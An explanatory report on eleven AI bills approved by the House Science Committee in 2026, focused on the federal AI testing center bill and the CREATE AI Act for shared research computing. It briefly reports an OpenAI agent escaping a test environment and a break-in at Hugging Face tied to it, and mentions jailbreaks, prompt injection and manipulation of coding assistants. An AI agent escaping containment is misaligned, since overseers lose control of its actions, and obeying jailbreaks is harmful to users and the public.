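# The House Science Committee's Eleven AI Bills of 2026

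## How eleven AI bills came out of one committee

The US House of Representatives Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved ten bills on artificial intelligence (AI) on June 25, 2026, and an eleventh, the USA Act, on July 21. Most of the new work would fall to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and science education. The bills' subjects include a federal center that tests advanced AI models, AI lessons in schools, and the water that data centers use. As the committee describes them, none of the bills would put a legal duty on a company that builds AI.

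Committee approval is an early step. A bill becomes law only after the full House and the Senate pass it in the same form and the president signs it, or after both chambers override a veto. None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### What the Science Committee controls

Each standing committee of the House works on bills within its assigned subjects. The House Science Committee's *Jurisdiction and Rules* lists NIST, the NSF, NASA, the National Weather Service, civilian energy research, science scholarships and non-military research in general. The committee has exclusive authority over NIST, the NSF, NASA and the White House science office, according to House Democrats' *Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*. A bill telling NIST to write guidelines or the NSF to pay for fellowships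 therefore goes through this committee.

The Science Committee has much less say over how companies behave. Consumer protection and the regulation of interstate commerce belong mainly to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, criminal law to the Judiciary Committee, and labor law to Education and Workforce. The division is not entirely clear, because one Science subcommittee's jurisdiction explicitly includes AI, as well as "regulatory" policy where it relates to technological development. Still, a bill that fined AI developers for breaking safety rules would normally have to go through Energy and Commerce.

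So the committee wrote bills it could advance by itself. NIST has little power to compel anyone, and mostly publishes measurement methods and guidance that companies can choose whether to follow. In the committee's highlights of the June package, the word "voluntary" appears in the entry for each of the six bills that NIST alone would lead. According to the highlights, the testing center covered by one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, could not regulate or make or enforce rules. The NSF bills instead provide scholarships, research awards and access to computers.

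### The two markups

A markup is a committee meeting at which members debate and propose changes to a bill, then vote on whether to send it to the full House. The chair decides which bills come up and when. The final vote is on a motion to report the bill, with a majority of the committee present. If the motion carries with a recommendation to pass, the committee has "favorably reported" the bill. The committee votes on changes it wants the House to make later and does not alter the bill's text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025).

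The House Science Committee adopted an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text, for nine of the eleven bills. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a substitute can carry a renegotiated policy, or it can make small corrections and mainly give the majority a way to end debate. The committee's record of the June meeting describes all eight substitutes adopted that day as "conforming and technical changes", and the July record uses the same phrase for the USA Act, so the phrase is a poor guide to how much each bill changed.

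The table gives the result for each bill. "CISA" is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "K–12" means kindergarten through the last year of high school.

| Bill | Number | Lead agency | Main instrument | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | H.R. 9341 | NIST | Voluntary guidelines for preparing federal datasets for AI training | 29–0 |
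| AI Security and Innovation Act | H.R. 9363 | NIST | A statute for the federal AI testing center, without regulatory powers | 29–0 |
| CREATE AI Act | H.R. 2385 | NSF | A shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers | 29–0 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | H.R. 9333 | NIST, consulting CISA | A voluntary reporting programme and national database for AI flaws | 29–0 |
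| NSF AI Education Act of 2025 | H.R. 5351 | NSF | Scholarships, fellowships and research on AI teaching | 33–0 |
| READ AI Models Act | H.R. 6461 | NIST | A pilot programme for voluntary documentation templates | 35–0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | H.R. 8893 | NIST | Research and voluntary standards for detecting and labeling AI-made content | 35–0 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | H.R. 9334 | NSF and NIST | Fellowships, training and a national framework of AI job skills | 35–0 |
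| LIFT AI Act | H.R. 5584 | NSF | Support for K–12 AI literacy materials and teacher training | 34–1 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | H.R. 9372 | NIST, consulting the Energy Department | Best practices and metrics for data center energy and water use | 34–1 |
| USA Act | H.R. 9326 | NIST | Federal support for US participation in international AI standards | Voice vote |

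Only two members voted against any of the bills. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, opposed the LIFT AI Act, and Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, opposed the data center bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) notes that neither gave a reason at the markup. The other differences in the table come from how many members were present to vote.

The USA Act has no tally because it went to a voice vote, in which members call out aye or no and the chair judges which side has more votes. The House Science Committee considered it in July along with three bills not directly linked to AI, on earthquake hazards, geothermal power and engineering biology, according to the committee's record of the meeting. Two Republicans, Webster and Jay Obernolte of California, introduced the bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy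 Roundup*. But the committee also adopted four amendments from Democrats.

All eleven are authorizing bills. An authorization is a law that creates a programme or gives an agency a task, and it may include a dollar figure for that work. The money has to come from an appropriation, a separate law that usually covers one year. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that the figure in an authorization is a ceiling on later funding under House and Senate rules, so Congress can provide less or nothing.

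Congress can also fund a program before authorizing it. It appropriated up to $10 million for the AI testing center for fiscal 2026, although the center has no statute of its own yet. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, Roll Call reported, but even if it became law, the center's budget would not change until Congress passed an appropriation.

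### How the bills compare with the Great American AI Act

On June 4, three weeks before the markup, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft (a text that members circulate for comment before introducing it) of a far more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presents it as a federal framework for governing AI and names two more Republicans and two more Democrats as supporters. But the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

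Obernolte sits on the Science Committee, and he was the sponsor of two of the June bills. He and Trahan are also both members of the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles commerce, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out, and their draft covers ground that belongs to both committees and to several others. It runs to 269 pages in four titles:

- Title I, on frontier AI governance, deals with the most capable general models. It would put the testing center into law, set safety and audit duties for large developers, and displace state laws on the development of AI models. It also has sections on fraud and free speech.
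- Title II, on the workforce, would fund AI education, collect data on what AI does to jobs, and change the notices that employers must give before mass layoffs.
- Title III, on cybersecurity, would renew an expired law on sharing threat information and pay for security work on widely used open-source software.
- Title IV covers research, development and international cooperation, including testbeds, technical standards, public datasets and shared computing.

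Several of the committee's bills look like pieces of this draft, and five match it closely, going by the committee's summaries and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The CREATE AI Act corresponds to section 423, which would write the same shared research resource into law. The READ AI Models Act corresponds to section 123, on a NIST pilot for a documentation template, and the LIFT AI Act to section 211, on AI literacy in schools. The NSF AI Education Act covers the same subjects as section 231, on scholarships and fellowships, and section 233, on research into AI teaching.

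The fifth match pairs the AI Security and Innovation Act with section 102 of the draft. Both would establish the testing center in law, but they differ greatly on its powers. Under the draft, the center would also license the private auditors who check AI developers, and could collect fees from both the auditors and the largest developers. The committee's bill would instead ban the center from having regulatory powers. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, five times the annual figure in the committee's bill.

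Four other bills overlap with the draft more loosely:

- The USA Act shares its subject with section 411, on international AI standards. The draft would have the Energy Department and NIST build coalitions with like-minded governments and would keep China out unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with world trade rules. The committee's summary of the USA Act dwells on a private-sector-led approach and better federal coordination.
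- The AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act is a cousin of section 421. That section would have the White House science office list which federal datasets to release first, while the bill would have NIST advise agencies on how to prepare them.
- The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act expands on a few lines of section 102. The draft's text, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), gives the testing center a long list of duties, and one of them is to develop tools and voluntary guidelines for detecting and labeling synthetic content.
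- The data center bill had no real counterpart until the markup itself, when the committee adopted an Obernolte amendment for a federal study of liquid cooling, the subject of section 424. The draft has no section on measuring energy and water use.

The remaining two bills, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act and the Workforce for AI Trust Act, do not match any section of the draft. The draft's closest provision to the first bill would require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

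The eleven bills touch only ten of the 45 sections listed after the short title in Obernolte's draft of the Great American AI Act, even counting every loose overlap: two of the eleven sections in Title I, four of the 21 in Title II, none of the three in Title III and four of the ten in Title IV. Ten is a generous count because it includes section 232, which would create up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. The committee voted down an amendment to the NSF AI Education Act that would have allowed the same number of centers. It also defeated a second amendment, similar to the draft's section 221, that would have put an NSF programme called ExpandAI into law.

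Counting sections also gives a one-paragraph instruction the same weight as a regulatory scheme. The draft's two main sections on frontier developers, which cover transparency and audits, fill about 35 pages, and nothing in the eleven bills replaces them. The bills also omit the protection for whistleblowers, the displacement of state law (preemption), the higher fines for fraud, and the study of government pressure on AI platforms. They leave out all fifteen sections on labor-market data and help for displaced workers, as well as the whole cybersecurity title.

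Jurisdiction accounts for most of those gaps. The fraud sections amend the criminal code, for instance, and the layoff notices fall under labor law. However, the draft would also set up AI testbeds run by the Energy Department and NIST, research prizes run by the White House science office, and an NSF contest for forecasting AI's effects on jobs. Those seem to fall within the Science Committee's jurisdiction, but none of them appear in the committee's summaries of the eleven bills.

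The draft also borrowed from existing bills. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) has a lower number than a bill with 2025 in its title, which suggests it was introduced no later than that year. Anna Eshoo of California sponsored an earlier version in the previous Congress. Obernolte and Trahan were gathering existing proposals as well as writing new ones, so the committee is very unlikely to have taken that bill from their draft. On July 23, two days after the second markup, the draft's sponsors introduced the frontier-model rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft.

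### Babin's case and Lofgren's complaint

Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, argued for the June bills mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. In his published opening statement, he said that American institutions employ almost three in five of the most-cited AI researchers, and that US AI companies drew about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total. He contrasted this with heavy Chinese investment. He also tied the bills to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which the committee had discussed in January with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

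Babin argued for federal action even though those figures describe a country that is already winning with private money. He thought the market would not by itself supply access to government data and computing power, a trained workforce, or technical standards that companies agree on by consensus and adopt voluntarily. He also wanted the testing center to have more money than its bill provides, perhaps more than the amendments before the committee proposed, but he asked members to decide the amount later so that a fight over it would not endanger the bill.

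Zoe Lofgren of California, the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), backed all ten. She called them "smart and essential bills" in her prepared remarks, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026). One of them, the Workforce for AI Trust Act, was her own, and the Republican Frank Lucas cosponsored it.

By the end of the day, Rep. Zoe Lofgren was less happy with the meeting. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), she welcomed the result but complained that the process had strayed from the committee's usual good faith. She said Republicans had struck down several Democratic priorities, and others were "completely barred from consideration" because raising them would have risked the loss of a whole bill. The subjects she named were young people's exposure to AI, data centers, and community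 colleges.

The amendment record partly supports her. The House Science Committee Democrats' list, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, has 18 Democratic amendments, not counting full-text substitutes. The committee adopted nine by voice vote and defeated two in recorded votes, and sponsors withdrew the other seven. That is a decent success rate for a minority party, and the nine include one on how AI in the classroom affects children. One of the two defeated amendments concerned community colleges. The record is less clear on young people, because the proposals for child safety assessments, age verification and screen-time controls are all listed as withdrawn, and the list doesn't include reasons. Members withdraw amendments for many reasons, and Obernolte withdrew two of his own that day.

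Her charge about data centers is the best supported. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, told the committee that she had planned an amendment on how data centers' energy and water use affects the communities around them. She said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered it, though she was not sure whether the threat came from Babin or from staff. She did not offer the amendment. In Roll Call's account, Babin did not deny the threat. He replied that he encouraged robust debate, but that members should not assume the committee would take up an idea just because someone offered it as an amendment.

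The two parties' records of the amendment differ. The Democrats' page lists it as withdrawn, along with another that Rivas had proposed for the LIFT AI Act, while the majority's page lists neither. If there was a threat, it was believable, because the chair controls the agenda and committee members very rarely use the procedures for overruling him. A Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had sponsored the bill at risk. If Rivas had pressed on, her own party might have lost the only one of the ten bills that dealt with data centers' energy and water use.

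## The AI Security and Innovation Act: a legal basis for the federal AI testing center

The federal government tests advanced AI models at a small office inside NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies volunteer their models, sometimes before release, and CAISI's staff measure what the models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. FedScoop notes that the office still lacks formal authorization from Congress, which the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would provide. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, a week before the markup. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists four cosponsors: Democrat Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and three Republicans, including the committee's chair, Brian Babin.

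### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set the office up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to EA Crux Project's reference wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and ran the first joint US–UK government evaluation of a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had no direct regulatory power then either.

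The Trump administration kept the office and most of its work but dropped "safety" from its name. As late as May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name that kept the word, but days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI instead. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, treated the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Lutnick had described that mission at an awards ceremony the week before, saying the government would offer a place to check whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

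The office's third name came from the president. In late September 2026, Donald Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that federal agencies took up the term even though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. By mid-October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties as the 2025 list, with "AI" changed to "SI".

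The Commerce Department can rename CAISI by announcement, which shows how little legal protection the center has. Under the same authority, the department could give the center different work, merge it into another part of NIST or close it. If a statute had created the center, named it and listed its duties, the executive branch would need another statute to undo any of that. Congress's main control over the center is a one-year appropriation, which sets a maximum for spending but no minimum.

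H.R. 9363 would write the center's fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, into law. But the last clause of the committee's text, which updates a table of contents, still has the heading "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

### What the center would do

The main source for the bill's contents is the full-text replacement that the committee adopted, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the center within NIST and three months to appoint a director. The director's main duties would be to:

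- evaluate and improve the security of AI systems against a list of named threats, including jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), tampering, data leaks and the theft of a model by extraction;
- sign voluntary agreements with companies to test their systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats;
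- evaluate American systems and those from "foreign adversaries", a term that the bill borrows from defense law and that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, then assess whether companies adopt them and what stops those that don't;
- compare American and adversary systems on key capabilities over time.

Most of these duties apply to "covered" AI systems, a term the bill leaves the center to define. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition based on the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. It would have to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It could also update the definition later, which is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, though the center wouldn't be a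 regulator. In practice, a future director, with those agencies, would decide how much of the industry the center looks at.

A company that wants an evaluation would typically start by signing an agreement. Any organization with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate covered systems could do so, unless it is located in an adversary country. The center would then run classified or unclassified tests. This would expand its work, because its present mission covers only unclassified evaluations. Afterward, the director could publish the results or keep them private.

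Companies would not have to take part. The center could still examine some models without an agreement, because the bill separately requires it to evaluate American and adversary systems whether or not it has one. It already evaluates Chinese models this way. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. But a company could deny the center all access to an unreleased model, and the bill would not penalize it.

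### What the center could not do

One sentence on the center's powers states that the section "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority." Congress could still grant such powers later, so the bill could coexist with a law like the Great American AI Act draft, under which the center would license private auditors.

The confidentiality clause may matter more. Information that a company gives the center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. The rationale is that companies will share more with a tester if they know the material won't be used to fine them.

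It could also produce an awkward result. Suppose a company shares an unreleased model, and tests show that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The clause protects information "shared with or provided to" the director, which would clearly include internal documents. It is much less clear whether the clause also protects the center's own findings from testing the model. If it does, the federal government would learn about the danger but couldn't use that knowledge against the company, and neither could California or New York. If it doesn't, companies get less protection than they may think. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether the clause covers test findings.

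The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The center could exchange staff and information with similar institutes abroad, except those in the adversary countries. The Commerce Secretary would report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The secretary could also study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

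The section would expire five years after enactment, but the bill authorizes funding for six fiscal years. If the bill became law in early 2027, the section would lapse in early 2032, with roughly half of the last authorized fiscal year left.

### The amendments the committee adopted

The committee added three Democratic amendments by voice vote. Each gives the center something to study or write without giving it any power over companies.

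Bill Foster of Illinois added an amendment on developing standards for agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, such as by browsing websites and running code. NIST had already announced an initiative to ensure that the next generation of AI "can function securely on behalf of its users", so the amendment would require some of the work that NIST had chosen to do. On July 16, three weeks after the markup, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI later took responsibility. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, as Lau and colleagues recount. Testing a chatbot's answers would not show which systems an agent like this can reach or who can stop it.

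Rep. Valerie Foushee's amendment covers research on explainability and interpretability. The terms overlap, but explainability usually means giving people a usable account of why a system produced a particular result, while interpretability means working out what is happening inside the model. The committee's text already listed interpretability among the subjects for voluntary standards. The amendment adds research on frontier systems, according to her office's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). It seems right for research to come before standards, since it is hard to write a standard for explaining a model that nobody can yet explain very well.

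An amendment from George Whitesides of California has the center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems improve AI with little human direction. Some company leaders share the worry that progress could speed up until testers and lawmakers can no longer keep pace. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory testing of advanced models and named autonomous self-improvement as one of four risks that should allow a government to block a release, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Whitesides's amendment only calls for monitoring. It is still probably the most useful of the three amendments, because companies can automate their own research long before the public sees a product, and the bill's original comparison of American and adversary systems might not detect this.

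Foushee also offered and withdrew an amendment that would have added AI child safety assessments. The bill's tests focus on national and economic security, which would not naturally include a chatbot's effect on a lonely 13-year-old. A director who wanted to study that could probably rely on a clause allowing evaluations of "any relevant" AI system. But the bill does not require such studies, and a center with a small budget will presumably do its required work first.

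### Money and people

| | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Money Congress has provided |
| H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million | Authorization only |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn |

At the markup, Obernolte called the funding figure in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to the level in the Great American AI Act draft, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed and suggesting that the sponsors would have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the floor. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew another amendment on the center's appropriations.

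The center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its UK counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The bill's $20 million would bring the American center to about a quarter of that, if Congress later appropriated all of it. Obernolte's $100 million would have put it ahead of the British institute.

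The EA Crux wiki gives the original institute's starting budget as $10 million too, but the center has since taken on tests for more companies, evaluations of Chinese models and guidance on statistical methods for testing. It also has agreements with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, and with the nonprofit OpenMined for joint research. H.R. 9363 would add a definition that four agencies have to coordinate on, an annual report, classified testing and the three subjects from the amendments. Twice the money seems unlikely to cover all of this work.

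The cap on expert hires may limit the center more than its budget does. To help the government compete with AI companies for researchers, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The vice president earns less than $300,000 a year, so basic pay for all 15 would total less than $4.5 million, under a quarter of the authorization. Extra money could buy computing time, contractors and ordinary staff, but it would not raise the cap on these experts.

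The cap is also loosely drafted. It limits appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's power to hire the center's ordinary employees. Read literally, the bill would allow the center only 15 new hires in all. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and Roll Call describes the cap as a limit on technical experts. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap, again saying that the right number was not yet clear.

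### Testing in 2026

In May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for security risks before public release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted models. The center was therefore working with five of the largest American developers before Congress considered the bill.

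On June 2, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that built a larger system around this kind of testing. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order expressly rules out a mandatory license or preclearance, which Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* contrasts with some officials' earlier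 talk of an "FDA for AI".

The order put agencies other than CAISI in charge. The National Security Agency administers the classified benchmarks, and the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead their development, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). NIST also takes part, but BGR notes that the signed order has the lead agencies consult its director through the Commerce Secretary, while the May draft had them consult the director directly. The president thus assigned much of the classified testing to an intelligence agency in the same month that the Science Committee voted to give that work to the center.

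About two weeks after the order, the government went beyond voluntary cooperation. It asked Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported jailbreak. When Amodei refused, the administration imposed export controls on the models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users, so it cut off public access to both models worldwide. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, joined the talks about restoring access, and the Commerce Department lifted the last controls on June 30. The Science Committee held its markup one day before access to Mythos 5 was partially restored.

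At the end of June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners for roughly two weeks at the White House's request, while CAISI did additional safety tests. After OpenAI released the models widely in July, a White House official denied having approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" in a voluntary process.

### An empty director's office and a move toward the White House

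Fall left in July after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the departure as a resignation, and nobody gave a public reason. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the government hired and then fired Burns within days in April. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and began looking for a replacement. The center still had no permanent director in early November.

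By then it was also unclear who was running the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. The Associated Press published a somewhat milder account on November 8, in which two former officials said the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

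Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others saw a chance for the center to gain influence and perhaps money. In support of the critics' concern, the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Members of Congress started asking why in August.

The center is still publishing some guidance. By early December it had issued key practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, a relevant subject after the Hugging Face break-in. It had also asked for public comments, until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. These documents should help other testers, but they do not include what the center found when it tested GPT-5.6.

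### Would a statute change much?

The June events gave supporters of legislation their best arguments. Lori Trahan, Obernolte's partner on the Great American AI Act draft, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said the government's approval requirements kept changing and were secret "even to the administration itself". Both complaints support setting rules for when the government may hold back a model, but H.R. 9363 contains none. Officials outside the center imposed the export controls and made the White House's request to OpenAI, and they could do the same again if the bill became law.

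The bill would have helped a little with the center's troubles in 2026. The president could not have renamed the center, and closing it would have required an act of Congress. But the Commerce Secretary could still have fired a director after a few days, because the bill sets no term of office and no grounds for removal. Its three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment, not to later vacancies. The bill places the center in NIST but does not bar White House officials from sharing in its management. Because publication would be optional, the center could still have stopped reporting its results, as it did. If Congress wants an independent tester, requiring the center to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would probably help more than making its name permanent.

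A more basic objection is that voluntary testing without enforcement changes little, whatever its legal status, because a company can refuse the test or ignore the result. Amodei's support for mandatory testing suggests that at least one large developer doesn't think goodwill is enough. OpenAI did delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 while the center ran its tests, but it agreed to do so within weeks of the government forcing a competitor's models off the market. Voluntary testing worked in that case under a threat of government action that did not come from CAISI.

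This objection is mostly right about companies' behavior, but it gives too little weight to what the government needs to know before it acts. The export controls on Anthropic reportedly began after Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. Amodei thought the flaw was too narrow to justify pulling the models. The White House's first condition for their return was a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards, which outside experts thought might be impossible. A well-staffed testing center could have told both sides how serious the problem was. That is a good reason to have one even if it can't give orders, but its ability to do this work depends at least as much on the budget and the hiring cap, which the committee left for later, as on its legal status.

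## The CREATE AI Act: shared computing power for researchers

The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) would also write an existing federal project into law. Since January 2024 the NSF has run a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers who can't get enough of them at their own institutions. Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors.

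### The gap between universities and companies

AI research runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud company, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Also in 2024, Meta said it planned to own more than 350,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs by December, as CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, noted.

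The gap is also growing. Allen and Taufer write that the computing used to train notable AI models doubles roughly every five months, which would multiply it almost 150 times over a three-year research grant. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

Plenty of useful research needs far less computing power. Among 2025 papers at leading language-processing conferences that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). But researchers can only report experiments they were able to run, so the figure may partly reflect the shortage of computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more total processing power tended to produce more cited work, while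 the number of GPUs mattered little. Rich institutions have other advantages too, so this doesn't prove that the processing power led to the citations.

### How the pilot works

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors in the pilot. Much of the computing comes from existing government-supported supercomputers that also serve other kinds of research. Five of these systems had a total of 1,360 H100-class chips in January 2026, based on the list in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan et al., 2026). The NSF has also bought some hardware specifically for the pilot. Additions to two Illinois systems let them supply the pilot with the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That is about 300 A100s running nonstop.

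Companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, contribute cloud computing time, software, and credits for using their models. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had pledged one million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips.

Users of the pilot must work through an eligible organization physically in the United States, though most of the resources don't require US citizenship. A research project must have an AI component, finish within 12 months and make its results public. The proposal can be at most three pages long. At least two reviewers judge how well it fits the pilot's priorities, whether the team is ready and experienced, whether the method is feasible, and whether the researchers need the resources they request. The reviewers also check the calculations behind the request.

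A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and it can change the amount each project receives. Applicants get an answer within three months, and successful ones wait another one to three weeks for access. For small tests, a start-up award gives up to three months on one resource, with a decision in two weeks. Teachers can apply separately for resources to use in university courses.

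*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026. One team is training a model to identify farm pests. Another, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, showed how an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

However, counting awards can overstate how much research gets done. *After the Award* (2026), which examined the terms of AI access programs for academics, notes that a program may count an account as access even if the researcher can't use it with the relevant data. National resources can also go to universities that are already well equipped. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of the shared national systems from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters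 of the computing time.

### What the amended bill would set up

The committee's replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would require the NSF director to establish NAIRR, but only after determining that the pilot "is successful". It sets no deadline and doesn't define success. The NSF already describes the pilot as a success, so the condition may be a formality for now, but a reluctant director could use it to avoid establishing NAIRR. The clause also identifies the pilot by citing a 2023 executive order from Joe Biden that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

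The NSF director would oversee the resource in coordination with an existing interagency committee on AI. The director could hold a competition to choose a nongovernmental "Operating Entity", which would run the website, coordinate resources, train users and publish annual reports. As introduced, the bill also had a steering subcommittee led by the White House science office and a management office within the NSF, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2385 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025). The replacement has neither, a larger change than the committee's phrase "conforming and technical changes" suggests.

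Researchers, educators and students could use the resource if they work in the United States and belong to a college, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research center or a small business that has received federal money. The NSF and the White House science office could jointly add other categories. Users would get computing power, data, software, models, teaching materials and places to test AI systems.

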